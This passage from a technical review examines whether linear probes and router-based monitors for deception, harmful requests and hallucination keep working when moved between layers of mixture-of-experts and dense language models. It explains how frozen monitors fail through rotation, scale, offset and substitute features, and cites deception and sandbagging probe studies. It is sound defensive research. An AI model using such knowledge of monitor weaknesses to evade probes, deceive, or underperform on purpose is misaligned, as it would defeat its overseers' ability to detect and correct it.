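| Invisible to the router | 67% | 65–75% |

The 99% figure is almost guaranteed because the visible part determines the choice. Comparing the two figures for the next layer is more interesting. Ye and colleagues conclude that the visible part contains "almost no information" about the next choice, and that the experts turn the invisible content of one layer into the routing signal of the next.

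The first conclusion is too strong. These models have between 32 and 128 experts per layer, so a random guess would be right only 1–3% of the time, far below 35%. The invisible part also has many more dimensions for a probe to use. Comparing the visible part with an equally small slice of the invisible part would be a fairer test, but Ye and colleagues do not report this comparison.

There is a simpler alternative to the second conclusion. The next router may respond to directions that were already in the residual stream but that the current router does not use. In that case, the experts need not transform anything.

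### Does the signal move, or do the routers differ?

Ye and colleagues also compared each part with its counterpart one layer later. The invisible parts had a cosine similarity of 0.75–0.90 through most of the network, while the similarity of the visible parts was much lower. The researchers describe this as a routing signal that rotates from layer to layer while the other content accumulates.

Some of this contrast would appear even if the stream never changed. Suppose two successive layers of OLMoE had identical vectors and each router responded to its own random set of 64 dimensions. The visible parts would then have an expected cosine of about 0.03, and the invisible parts about 0.97.

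Real routers overlap more than random ones. Ye and colleagues found that router weights tend to be largest on the dimensions where activations are largest, with an average correlation of about 0.6. In the layers they list, the largest 2% of dimensions predicted the top expert with 31–78% accuracy, compared with 1–6% for a random 2%. But a low cosine between visible parts may mean only that the two routers respond to different directions. A feature that one router detects and the next does not may still be in the stream, in its old direction, where an ordinary linear probe could detect it.

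The information in the routing signal also varies with depth. Ye and colleagues found that a token's language, identity and position lie mainly in the invisible part, especially in the middle layers. This agrees with an earlier result. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* reports that in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128 experts in each of its 48 layers, different languages use similar experts in the middle layers and more distinct ones near the first and last layers.

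The same paper tested this by blocking experts that mainly processed one language. For Swahili, blocking them in early layers cut accuracy on maths problems from 54.8% to 6.8%, and blocking them in late layers cut it to 20.4%. Blocking them in the middle layers reduced it only to 48.0%. A monitor that identified languages from router outputs would therefore get much less information about language from the middle layers, even if someone solved the problem of matching coordinates.

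### One rule for many layers

Labzin and colleagues asked whether the visible parts of different layers are versions of the same signal in different coordinates. They first subtracted the average row from each router, which leaves the choice of experts unchanged. They then wrote the visible part at layer $l$ as a short list of coordinates, $x_l$, and used Procrustes alignment to fit a rotation $Q_l$ for each layer. Finally, they fitted a single linear rule to all the layers together:

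$$s_l = Q_l^\top x_l, \qquad s_{l+1} \approx A s_l + b.$$

They also centred and rescaled each layer's coordinates. The table shows how well different rules predicted the next layer's state on new text, measured by $R^2$, the share of that state's variance that the rule explains.

| Model | Layers | Experts per layer | One rule, before alignment | No change, after alignment | One rule, after alignment | Separate rule for each layer |
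|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | 24 | 32 | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| OLMoE | 16 | 64 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Phi-tiny | 32 | 16 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| IBM model with a shared expert | 40 | 62 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.49 |

After alignment, the single rule explained 79–90% as much variance as separate rules did. In OLMoE it needed about 4,000 parameters, compared with about 60,500 for the separate rules. Random rotations left $R^2$ between 0.03 and 0.22, so a rotation helps only if it fits the data.

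The figures before alignment may be low even when two routers respond to the same directions, because the singular value decomposition is computed separately for each layer and may order or flip the axes differently. The gain from alignment therefore does not measure how far the routing signal moves within the residual stream.

Labzin and colleagues also checked whether they had merely rediscovered the fact that the residual stream changes slowly. They compared the routing coordinates with an equal number of the stream's main directions of variation. These were much easier to predict from one layer to the next, with an $R^2$ of 0.79–0.86, compared with 0.37–0.54 for the routing coordinates. But a decoder trained on them recovered only 41–80% of the chosen experts, while one trained on the routing coordinates recovered 99% or more. Routing information is thus less predictable across layers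 than the bulk of the stream. (Phi-tiny's routing $R^2$ was 0.71 in the first experiment and 0.42 in this one, an unexplained difference that makes its results the least certain.)

One experiment tested whether the aligned states matter to the model by replacing the real routing states in layers 9–13 of Granite with predicted ones. The prediction loss rose by 0.007, compared with 0.101 when the rotations were shuffled and 0.112 when one rule was applied without alignment. The rotations therefore capture something the model uses.

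The shared structure has clear limits, several of which Labzin and colleagues point out themselves:

- **Routers are not interchangeable.** Averaging router weights across layers, or using one layer's router in another, badly damaged the models.
- **Errors build up.** When they replaced the states in ten successive layers of Phi-tiny, the loss rose by 0.30, roughly a 35% increase in perplexity (a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text).
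- **The predictable part is not the part that settles the choice.** In OLMoE, the two strongest routing dimensions had an $R^2$ of 0.70, but their predicted values identified only 32% of the chosen experts. Using all 63 dimensions lowered $R^2$ to 0.49 and raised the share of correct experts to 70%, or between five and six of the eight.
- **The benefit varies by model.** In the IBM model, the learned rule was not consistently better than assuming no change.

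These results are compatible with a routing signal that rotates. Suppose the signal consists of two numbers, $(a, b)$, and that the coordinates turn by 90° between layers 1 and 2 and by 180° between layers 2 and 3. A probe would find

$$(a, b), \qquad (-b, a), \qquad (b, -a).$$

No single matrix describes both steps, and a monitor that reads the first coordinate gets $a$, then $-b$, then $b$. If we undo the accumulated rotation, however, the signal is $(a, b)$ at every layer, and the rule "no change" predicts it perfectly. Ye and colleagues measured the signal before any such correction, and Labzin and colleagues measured it afterwards. For monitoring, the first premise can therefore hold while the second fails.

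### Is an expert a meaningful unit?

If each expert had one clear function, we could match experts across layers by function. Two recent studies disagree about how far this is possible.

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) argue that experts can be interpreted as units. They first trained small classifiers to recognise 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and kinds of code, using 1 to 64 neurons. A single neuron was often enough inside an expert, but usually not in a dense MLP. OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion parameters per token, did better than the dense OLMo 7B.

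The comparison favours the experts, though. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues reported the best result from any layer and any expert. In OLMoE they could pick from 1,024 experts, while a dense model has only one MLP per layer. They also tested each expert only on tokens that the router had already sent to it, which may make the classification easier.

They then used a language model to write a one-sentence label for each expert, based on the 20 passages where the expert contributed most to the residual stream. Another model used the label to distinguish ten passages where the expert was active from ten where it was not. Most labels had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) above 0.8. The labels tend to describe narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, rather than broad subjects such as biology.

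Herbst and colleagues also wrote sentences that should activate a particular expert and make it promote a particular word. In most cases, the expert was among the top eight contributors to that word. For comparison, they gave the same experts sentences written for other experts, and the router left the mismatched experts out 80% of the time. Even a router that used all experts equally would leave out any given expert 87.5% of the time, because OLMoE runs 8 of its 64 experts for each token.

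In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) argue that each expert handles unrelated things, much as a single neuron can respond to several unrelated features. For each expert, they used SAEs to find the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it. They then grouped the features by meaning into about 50 clusters. If an expert had one subject, all 20 of its features should fall into one cluster, while 20 random features would fall into about 17. The experts' features covered an average of 11.3 clusters in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in the last layer of OLMoE. One expert, for example, responded both to C preprocessor directives and to herbs and spices.

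This measure counts all 20 features equally, so an expert with three dominant features and 17 minor ones could look more varied than it is. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that each expert specializes in one subject.

The two papers' label scores seem to conflict, but the tests were very different:

| | Herbst and colleagues | Lasy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Active passages in the test | 10 of 20 | 15 of 100 |
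| How they chose active passages | Largest contributions by the expert | Any passage with a token sent to the expert |
| F1 for always answering "active" | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| F1 for their own labels | Mostly above 0.8 | 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b, 0.60 on OLMoE |

Lasy and colleagues also ran the rival method under their own stricter conditions, where it scored 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE. On OLMoE, listing the 100 tokens most often routed to each expert did slightly better, at 0.34.

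Both descriptions could be partly right. An expert may produce especially large outputs for one task and smaller outputs for many others. A label based on the largest contributions would then describe the main task well and miss the rest. A monitor that treated the expert's activity as a sign of one topic would raise false alarms whenever the expert was active for its other tasks.

Neither study matched experts across layers. The examples in Herbst and colleagues suggest that experts' roles change with depth, from word endings in early layers to grammar in the middle and formatting near the end. If that pattern is general, many experts have no counterpart with the same role several layers away.

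### Paths

A path can be more specific than any expert on it. Suppose an expert in layer 8 handles spices and preprocessor directives, and one in layer 9 handles spices and contracts. Only tokens about spices would normally pass through both.

Ye and colleagues illustrate this by tracing 500 colons through Qwen3-30B-A3B. Colons in Python type annotations, colons that introduce a list, and colons in clock times took different paths through the model's 48 layers. The differences were visible only after they reordered the experts in every layer, because the paths were unreadable with the original numbering.

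They also recorded paths through layers 8 to 16 of gpt-oss-20b for about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish. Tokens with the same path often had related meanings in different languages. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words for it, and another contained words for sugar, cholesterol and fat in three languages.

Tokens that share a path are bound to be more uniform than all the tokens sent to one expert. With 32 experts per layer, an average expert is the first choice for over 300,000 of the 10 million tokens. Nine layers allow $32^9$, or about 35 trillion, paths, so each path has far fewer tokens.

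A second experiment partly addresses this problem. Ye and colleagues sorted the tokens at each layer into 32 clusters, using the visible part, the invisible part or the whole vector, and then grouped tokens that stayed together from layer 8 to layer 16. At least 95% of the groups were interpretable in all three cases, so coherent meaning is not specific to the routing signal. But ten tokens from a group based on the visible part included 4.3 distinct tokens on average, compared with 1.4 for the whole vector and 1.1 for the invisible part, whose groups were mostly repetitions of one word. This is better evidence that the routing signal reflects a token's function rather than its identity.

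Complete paths are too specific to serve as general categories. Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts*, trained a model with 24 layers and 16 experts per layer, and recorded the top expert at each layer for 7.18 million tokens. They observed 6.26 million different paths, so most paths occurred only once. A sample of 7 million tokens can cover only a tiny fraction of the $10^{29}$ possible paths, although the paper emphasises how small the fraction is. The more common paths seem meaningful, since some were used mainly for punctuation and others for people's names or verbs such as "said".

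A monitor could use a path as input, but this would not make the monitor portable between layers. A path is a list of the experts chosen at particular layers, so the monitor would have to learn what each choice means at its layer.

### Designs that build in correspondence

Some models make the routers themselves correspond. Gu, Likhomanenko and Jaitly (2025), in *Omni-Router*, trained speech-recognition models in which all 16 layers use the same router matrix, though each layer keeps its own experts:

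$$z_l = W_{\text{shared}}\, h_l \quad \text{for every } l.$$

Expert 3 now has the same router row in every layer, so the same direction in the residual stream routes tokens to it in each one. An expert's number therefore has a consistent meaning for routing, but experts with the same number can still compute different things.

They compared this design with a standard model that had a separate router in each layer. In one example with four experts, they renumbered the experts so that layers 14 and 15 matched as well as possible, then counted how often a token went to the same expert in both layers. Their counts give agreement of 48% for the standard model and 84% for the shared router. The shared router also reduced word errors by an average of 8.2% relative to the standard design.

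*Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts*, from an overlapping team, shares each router among only a few successive layers. In the 24-layer language model, blocks of four layers worked best, with a perplexity of 12.29. Blocks of eight gave 12.53, and one router for all 24 layers gave 12.92, about the same as a separate router for each layer (12.91). Gu and colleagues suggest that one router cannot suit representations that change so much between the first layer and the last.

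After the researchers renumbered the experts using the Hungarian algorithm, a token's top expert in one layer matched its top expert in the next 85.6% of the time with blocks of four, and 62% of the time with separate routers. Even 62% is far above the roughly 6% we would expect if 16 equally used experts had no connection across layers. Ordinary routers therefore seem to develop a good deal of functional correspondence during training, which the arbitrary numbering hides.

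The two papers give conflicting accounts of how a shared router affects the experts. Both report experiments that sent tokens to the wrong experts at random. In the speech models, this did more damage when the router was shared, which Gu and colleagues took as a sign that the experts were more specialised. In the language model, it did much less damage when the router was shared, raising perplexity by 237% rather than 5,328%, and the later paper presents this as robustness. The models differ in several ways, including the number of experts they run per token, so it is unclear which result would hold more widely.

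A third design, described in *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (Javat and Kazakov, 2026), gives the routers a memory in the form of a vector of 128 numbers that only the routers can read. Each layer adds an update to the vector, so it keeps the same coordinates throughout the network, much as the residual stream does. Javat and Kazakov tested the design in two small models with 16 experts per layer. Removing the vector's contribution changed the chosen pair of experts in 88% of routing decisions in one model and 70% in the other.

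Even so, the new vector held no more information about later routing than the residual stream. Probes on the vector predicted a later layer's top expert with 81% and 77% accuracy, while probes on 128 trained directions in the residual stream reached 83% and 84%. The new vector's advantage is that its coordinates are ready to use, while the directions in the residual stream have to be learned.

### Monitors that read router outputs

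Some monitors already use routing information. *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano, 2026) introduces InnerExpert, a detector for false statements. At each layer, it records, among other things, the router's entropy (how evenly the router spreads its probability over the experts), how often each expert has run, and how similar the experts' outputs are. It combines these with two signals also available in dense models. The best version had an average AUROC of 0.88 for whole answers from OLMoE and 0.91 for those from Google's Gemma 4 26B.

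HaluNet, a detector that does not use routing, scored 0.85 and 0.90 in the same tests, so the routing signals may add only a little. Collecting and classifying InnerExpert's signals roughly tripled the time needed to generate text.

There is less evidence on harmful requests. *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (2026) found only a modest difference in expert use between benign and harmful prompts. It compared averages over ten prompts of each kind, too few to rule out a useful signal. The choice of experts may also be a poor summary of what the router computes. In *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), uncertainty in the router's raw scores detected unfamiliar questions better than the entropy of its final probabilities did.

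InnerExpert does not assume that any signal means the same thing in different layers. It lists the signals from each layer in a fixed order, and Fonseca and colleagues trained a new detector for each model. To see why this matters, consider a monitor that applies weights $v$ to the router scores of layer $l$:

$$v \cdot z_l = v \cdot W_l h_l = (W_l^\top v) \cdot h_l.$$

This is a linear probe on the residual stream with readout direction $W_l^\top v$. If we apply the same $v$ to the next layer's scores, the readout direction becomes $W_{l+1}^\top v$. This new direction depends on the arbitrary numbering of that layer's experts, so we have no reason to expect the monitor to work.

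Renumbering the experts does not change router entropy, but what entropy indicates may still vary. Used alone as a sign of a false answer, high router entropy had an AUROC of 0.57 on OLMoE and 0.33 on Gemma, where false answers tended to have lower entropy than true ones. This is a difference between models, and Fonseca and colleagues did not test whether it also occurs between layers.

Procrustes alignment is a possible fix. A developer could train the monitor on the aligned state, with weights $c$, and compute $c \cdot Q_l^\top x_l$ at each layer. Fitting the rotations requires running the same text through all the layers, but not labels. The results of Labzin and colleagues suggest how well this might work if $c$ stays fixed. Predicting "no change" after alignment explained between 14% and 61% of the variance in the next layer's state, though a particular feature could be more or less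 stable than this. Shared routers should make the task easier within a block, because the scores there already have common coordinates.

No published study appears to have trained a monitor on one layer's router outputs and applied it to another's. Such a test would compare four versions at the second layer: the frozen monitor, the monitor with matched expert numbers, the monitor with aligned coordinates, and a newly trained monitor. It should also include a frozen probe on the residual stream. The router scores are a linear function of the stream, so a linear probe on the stream can reproduce any linear probe on the scores, and the stream's coordinates do not depend on how the experts are numbered.

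## Moving a monitor between layers of one model

A linear probe trained on the residual stream at one layer can compute a score at any other, because every layer writes to the same axes. Whether the score is useful depends on whether a feature present at both layers can be read in the same coordinates. Moving a probe between layers of one model tests this under easy conditions, since the weights, prompts and labels stay the same.

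### What a frozen probe needs

Let $h$ be the activation at the layer where a probe was trained and $h'$ the activation at the new layer. Suppose for now that the layers in between apply an invertible matrix $A$ and add a constant vector:

$$h' = Ah + c.$$

To find a probe that gives every input its old score, we substitute $h = A^{-1}(h' - c)$ into $w \cdot h + b$:

$$w \cdot h + b = (A^{-\top} w) \cdot h' + \big(b - w \cdot A^{-1} c\big).$$

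The equivalent probe at the new layer therefore has the direction $A^{-\top}w$, where $A^{-\top}$ is the transpose of the inverse, and a shifted offset. A frozen probe keeps the old $w$ and $b$, and so computes

$$w \cdot h' + b = (A^\top w) \cdot h + w \cdot c + b.$$

This preserves the order of all possible activations only if $A^\top w = \lambda w$ for some positive number $\lambda$. Even then, $\lambda$ scales the scores and $w \cdot c$ shifts them, so the old threshold may no longer be right.

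If $A$ is a rotation, $A^{-\top} = A$, and the readout direction has to turn with the activations. As noted earlier, a probe can also fail when its feature stays put and another one moves. Suppose the first of two coordinates holds the monitored feature, the second holds the length of the prompt, and the new layer adds the second to the first:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad w = (1, 0).$$

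The frozen probe now reads $h_1 + h_2$ and will flag long prompts. The equivalent probe is $(1, -1)$, which subtracts the length again.

The sum used earlier to follow a feature through the residual stream also gives the frozen probe's score exactly, whether or not the layers are linear. If $u$ is everything the intervening layers add, then

$$w \cdot h' + b = (w \cdot h + b) + w \cdot u.$$

A constant $w \cdot u$ affects only the threshold. If it varies with something unrelated to the monitored property, the ranking suffers too.

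*How are linear representations learned?* (2026) proves a related result for a probe that is trained to distinguish squares from circles on red shapes and then tested on blue ones. For each colour, the paper subtracts the average activation for circles from the average for squares. The cosine between the two difference vectors determines how well the probe transfers. At 1, the two vectors point in the same direction. At 0, the probe is at right angles to the blue difference vector, and below 0 it points the wrong way. The same geometry applies if we replace the two colours with two layers.

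### A worked example

Suppose harmless and harmful prompts form two Gaussian clouds at the old layer, with variance 1 in every direction and centres three standard deviations apart. The best readout direction runs from one centre to the other. If the centres are $s$ apart along any readout direction, the AUROC is $\Phi(s/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For $s = 3$, the AUROC is 0.983.

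If the new layer rotates the difference between the classes by an angle $\theta$, the separation along the old direction shrinks to $3\cos\theta$. The last column assumes a threshold with a 5% false-positive rate.

| Rotation | Separation along the old direction | AUROC | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 3.00 | 0.983 | 91% |
| 35° | 2.46 | 0.959 | 79% |
| 60° | 1.50 | 0.856 | 44% |
| 90° | 0 | 0.5 | 5% |
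| 120° | −1.50 | 0.144 | 0.1% |

A newly trained probe would have an AUROC of 0.983 in every row. The frozen probe's AUROC falls slowly at first, which may be why *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports similar AUROCs on successor models in which the relevant direction had rotated by up to 35°. Recall falls much faster, and when the AUROC is 0.856, the monitor misses more than half the attacks at this false-positive rate.

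A random direction in 4,096 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with the class difference, so the separation is about 0.05 and the AUROC is within 0.02 of chance.

If the direction stays the same but the new layer shifts every activation one standard deviation towards the harmless side, the AUROC is still 0.983. However, recall at the old threshold, which was set 1.645 standard deviations above the harmless centre to give a 5% false-positive rate, falls from 91% to 64%. An equal shift the other way raises recall to 99% and the false-positive rate to 26%. If instead every activation doubles and the harmless centre is at zero, the AUROC again does not change, but the false-positive rate rises to 21%.

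The ranking and the threshold therefore transfer separately. AUROC and correlation measure only the ranking, while accuracy at a fixed threshold depends on both, so low accuracy could mean that either or both failed to transfer.

### When random directions do well

The example makes random directions look harmless because its clouds vary equally in all 4,096 dimensions. Real activations vary mostly along far fewer directions. If the variation and the class difference were confined to ten dimensions, a random direction would typically have a cosine of about 0.32 with the difference, giving an AUROC of about 0.75, or 0.25 if it pointed the other way.

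*Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) tested a probe for conflicts between a prompt and a model's stored knowledge on new material. Depending on the layer, the average AUROC ranged from 0.19 to 0.96 in one comparison and from 0.29 to 0.97 in another. The scores of 0.22 at layer 8 and 0.18 at layer 11 were within the range that arbitrary directions produced at the same layers, so they do not establish that the feature had reversed direction.

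The scores were also stable when the researchers regenerated the text or retrained the probe. The researchers note that this stability isn't evidence of a signal, because any fixed direction has a fixed AUROC at each layer.

A transfer score therefore needs to be compared with the scores of random directions at the same layer. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), which looks for signs that a model can tell a test from real use, includes such a control, using random probes with the same statistics as the trained ones. The result can also depend on how the random directions are drawn. In the study of knowledge conflicts, the result at one layer was significant against one kind of random direction but not another.

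### Which layers share a readout

A transfer matrix has a row for each layer where a probe was trained and a column for each layer where it was tested. The diagonal contains each probe's score at the layer where it was trained. A block of high scores off the diagonal indicates a group of layers where a probe trained at one layer also works at the others.

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) repeatedly gave Google's Gemma 3 27B a choice between two tasks and used its choices to give each task a utility score. They then trained linear probes at 20 layers, from layer 2 to layer 59, to predict these scores from the activation at the end of the user's message. On new tasks, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was already about 0.6 at layer 2, peaked at 0.825 at layer 32, and declined slowly after that.

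The matrix has two blocks. A probe from any layer from about 26 onwards predicted utilities almost as well at the other layers in that range as at its own. Probes transferred poorly in both directions between the early block (layers 2–17) and the late block (layers 29–59). The readout directions followed the same pattern, with cosines of at least 0.5 within the late block, at least 0.8 between neighbouring layers in that block, and close to 0 between the early and late blocks.

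Gilg and colleagues conclude that a single axis remains stable across most of the network, though "about half" would be safer. The early block still needs explaining. Early probes work fairly well at their own layers, so the model may represent preference from the start and later rotate it. Alternatively, early probes may detect something else that predicts preference, such as the task's topic. One of the paper's experiments could help distinguish these explanations. When a prompt gave the model an evil persona, the layer-32 probe began to score harmful tasks above harmless ones, while a probe on a separate text encoder did not. If a layer-10 probe also failed to switch, it would probably be detecting the task's content rather than the model's preference.

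The cosines alone could not have established that the late block shares a readout. Within a single layer, Gilg and colleagues also trained separate probes for seven personas. The cosines between their weight vectors averaged only 0.09, yet the probes transferred between personas with an average correlation of about 0.44. This can happen when activations vary much more along some directions than others. Suppose the first of two uncorrelated coordinates has variance 9 and the second has variance 1. The probes $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ are perpendicular, but their scores have a correlation of

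$$\frac{9 - 1}{9 + 1} = 0.8.$$

Both probes depend mostly on the first coordinate. Weight cosines can therefore make transfer look worse than it is.

Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, found an even sharper boundary in a small eight-layer transformer trained to solve Sudoku. They trained 243 probes per layer, one for each combination of a digit and a row, column or box, to tell whether the digit was already there. Probes from layers 1–3 failed at every later layer, while those from layers 4–7 transferred almost perfectly among themselves. The researchers conclude that the early layers have not yet computed this description of the board, which would explain why the early probes did not transfer.

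Kniazev and Fijalkow measured transfer by exact match, which counts a set of answers as right only if every one of them is. This is a strict test of both the threshold and the direction. A probe that gets each of nine independent answers right 90% of the time gets all nine right only 39% of the time. In a second experiment, they applied the frozen probes to later points in the solution of the same puzzles. Exact match fell towards zero, but the AUROC of probes from the middle layers stayed at 1.0. As the grid filled up, nearly every digit was present nearly everywhere, and thresholds set for sparse grids were wrong.

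Zacharopoulos, Tsoukala and colleagues (2026) found a case where transfer reverses, in *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically*. They ran sentences through a Greek version of Llama 3.1 8B that differed only in whether a clause used the usual subject–verb–object order or the less usual verb–subject–object order. Probes trained on layers from roughly 5 to 19 worked on the other layers in that range. But a single probe trained on layers 20–31 had an AUROC below chance when tested on earlier layers. The signs of the probe's coefficients also flipped around layer 22.

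The paper also highlights that the late probe classified 99.3% of the unusual sentences as usual. But the probe classified 98.0% of the usual sentences as usual too, so it was giving nearly every sentence the same label. A shift in the activations could cause this without any reversal. The AUROC is better evidence of a reversal, although the late layers carried little information about word order. The probes also read only four summary statistics of each layer (mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis), so the result does not show that a direction in the residual stream reversed.

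The blocks in these studies begin and end at different relative depths. The preference block starts around 42% of the way through Gemma and continues nearly to the end, while the block for Greek word order runs from about 16% to 61%. A layer range that suits one monitor may not suit another, even in the same model.

Directions also rotate at different speeds. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) tracks directions related to risk-taking in four models with 28 to 34 layers. The absolute cosine between a direction and its own version in another layer was about 0.5 at a distance of two layers and near chance at eight. One direction, based on risk-seeking personas, changed much less, with a cosine of 0.4–0.5 even at 14 to 16 layers. The angles between different directions within a layer followed a similar pattern at every depth, as they would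 if the whole set were rotating together, which is encouraging for attempts to correct the rotation.

### Deception probes

There is less evidence on safety monitors. *Linear Probe Accuracy Scales with Model Size and Benefits from Multi-Layer Ensembling* (Nordby, Pais and Parrack, 2026) reports that the directions used by deception probes rotate gradually from layer to layer. We therefore expect a frozen probe to work better after a short move than a long one. However, no published study appears to report transfer between every pair of layers for a monitor of deception or harmful requests.

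Researchers have more often kept the layer fixed and changed the data. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) compares lies that a model was told to tell with lies it told unprompted. Probes trained on responses with instructed lies were perfect on other instructed lies at all five layers tested. A probe trained on the prompts for instructed lies and tested on spontaneous ones had the following accuracy:

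| Layer | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.638 | 0.873 | 0.851 |

A developer who chose a layer only by accuracy on instructed lies would have had no reason to prefer layer 35 to layer 20. The failure at layers 20 and 25, which both scored exactly 0.500, may be partly due to the threshold, because a probe that labels every example the same way gets this score on balanced classes.

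### Three failures and how to tell them apart

A frozen probe can fail at a new layer because the model has not yet computed the feature there, represents it along a different direction, or represents it with a different scale or offset.

A feature is "not yet computed" at a layer if a simple classifier cannot extract it there. The information is in a sense in the model from the first layer, because the words of a request already determine whether it is harmful. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict which of four answers the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 would eventually give to a multiple-choice question. The probes could read the answer only between about layer 20 and about layer 60, so no adjustment to a layer-32 probe would make it work at layer 10.

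Activations grow with depth, so changes of scale between layers are common. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) measures refusal directions, which separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, and corrects for scale by dividing each direction by the average length of the activations at its layer. This leaves any offset in place.

Three tests distinguish the failures, and the table shows the result we would expect from each.

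| Cause of failure | Frozen probe's AUROC | Reset the threshold | Fit an alignment map | Retrain the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet computed | Low | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Rotated | Low | Fails | Works | Works |
| New scale or offset | High | Works | Works | Works |

To reset the threshold, a developer runs harmless prompts through the model and finds the score that only 5% of them exceed. This doesn't require examples of attacks, but measuring recall does. Stricter false-positive rates require many harmless prompts, because the threshold depends on only the highest-scoring ones. With 1,000 prompts and a target of 1%, it depends on about ten.

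Another way to correct scale and offset is to standardise the activations by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, as *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) does for its deception probes. A developer could recompute both statistics at the new layer, but should use the same mix of examples as before. Suppose the probe in the worked example was trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, and the new mean comes from live traffic with almost no attacks. The mean then moves by half the distance between the classes, or 1.5 standard deviations. If nothing else changed, the false-positive rate at the old threshold would rise from 5% to 44%.

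### Fitting an alignment map

Correcting a rotation takes paired activations from the two layers, but no labels. It is convenient to fit the map backwards, from the new layer to the old one:

$$\min_{M, e} \sum_i \lVert M h'_i + e - h_i \rVert^2, \qquad w' = M^\top w, \qquad b' = b + w \cdot e.$$

This avoids inverting $A$, which can greatly amplify errors if some directions have nearly vanished.

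Moving a probe between layers with an unrestricted least-squares map gives the same result as fitting a new probe directly to the old probe's scores. The moved probe can therefore reproduce only what the old probe measured, including its mistakes.

In *Activation Transport Operators*, Szablewski and Masiak (2025) tested how well such maps work in one language model. They predicted each later activation from an earlier one at the same token, then compared the actual and predicted values along an SAE's decoder vectors. When the map predicts a feature well, the earlier layer already contains it in linear form, and a probe for it could move back to that layer. When the map predicts a feature poorly, they infer that later layers computed it non-linearly.

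For features at layer 10, many predictions from one or four layers earlier were excellent ($R^2$ above 0.95), but fewer were excellent from longer distances. The estimated number of dimensions the map could carry fell from 2,198 between neighbouring layers to 1,453 at a distance of seven layers and 1,291 at ten. Linear prediction was generally less successful in the later layers. At layer 21, however, the average prediction was worst from ten layers earlier and improved again at longer distances. Szablewski and Masiak do not explain this exception.

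They also replaced the real activations at five of 256 token positions with predicted ones. This harmed the model's text prediction less than 1.2% as much as setting those activations to zero when the layers were fewer than five apart, and 7.1% as much when they were ten apart. These figures are averages, but a monitor depends on one direction, and a map fitted to ordinary text may reproduce a rare feature poorly. The right map can also depend on the context. *Representations in Motion* (2026) finds that the direction separating true statements from false ones under honest prompts and the corresponding direction under lying prompts rotate away from each other across the layers. A map fitted only on honest text might therefore fail on the lies that a deception monitor needs to catch.

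Restricting the map to a rotation reduces the risk of overfitting. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) aligns layers of the same model this way, using the Procrustes method described earlier. But a rotation can't fully correct changes other than rotations. In the example where a layer added prompt length to the monitored feature, the best rotation turns the probe from $(1, 0)$ to a direction proportional to $(1, -0.5)$, which removes only half the contamination. This assumes that the two coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

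### What retraining can and can't show

If a probe retrained on the new layer succeeds where the frozen probe failed, that layer contains some information that separates the classes. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) used this test to diagnose failed transfer between datasets. Its retrained probes used only the 100 directions along which the activations varied most.

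| Test set | AUROC of the transferred probe | AUROC of the retrained probe |
|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, "Confirm" version | 0.874 | 0.936 |
| Insider trading, "Report" version | 0.706 | 0.950 |
| Sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) | 0.606 | 0.869 |

In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), probes refitted on a new task scored 1.000 by layer 24 in all three versions of a model. A direction fitted on another task never exceeded 0.864 in one version and fell to 0.282 in another. All three versions therefore contained the information, but the original probe was measuring along the wrong direction. The refitted probes' scores do not measure transfer.

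When a probe retrained at a new layer fails, the layer may still contain the information, since a different kind of probe might have succeeded. Boppana and colleagues trained a linear probe on single tokens and an attention probe that combined many tokens. Both did best at layer 32 of DeepSeek-R1, where the linear probe reached 31.9% accuracy and the attention probe 88.0%. An attention probe trained on random labels reached only 28.2%, so the one trained on real labels was not simply working out the answers itself. Someone who tried only the linear probe would have wrongly concluded that the layer did not contain the answer.

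A successful retraining also does not prove that the new probe reads the same feature. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple true and false statements without the word "not". On such statements, the probes were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. But on negated versions, the probes from layers 4–10 had an AUROC close to 0, meaning they almost always scored false statements above true ones. Probes from the middle layers worked on both kinds.

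The probes on the early layers were probably detecting something like whether the statement's words belong together, which matches truth in simple statements but is reversed by negation. A developer who moved a truth monitor from layer 15 to layer 5 and retrained it on simple statements would therefore get a worse monitor despite an excellent score. The retraining test has to include examples for which the intended feature and its likely substitutes predict different labels.

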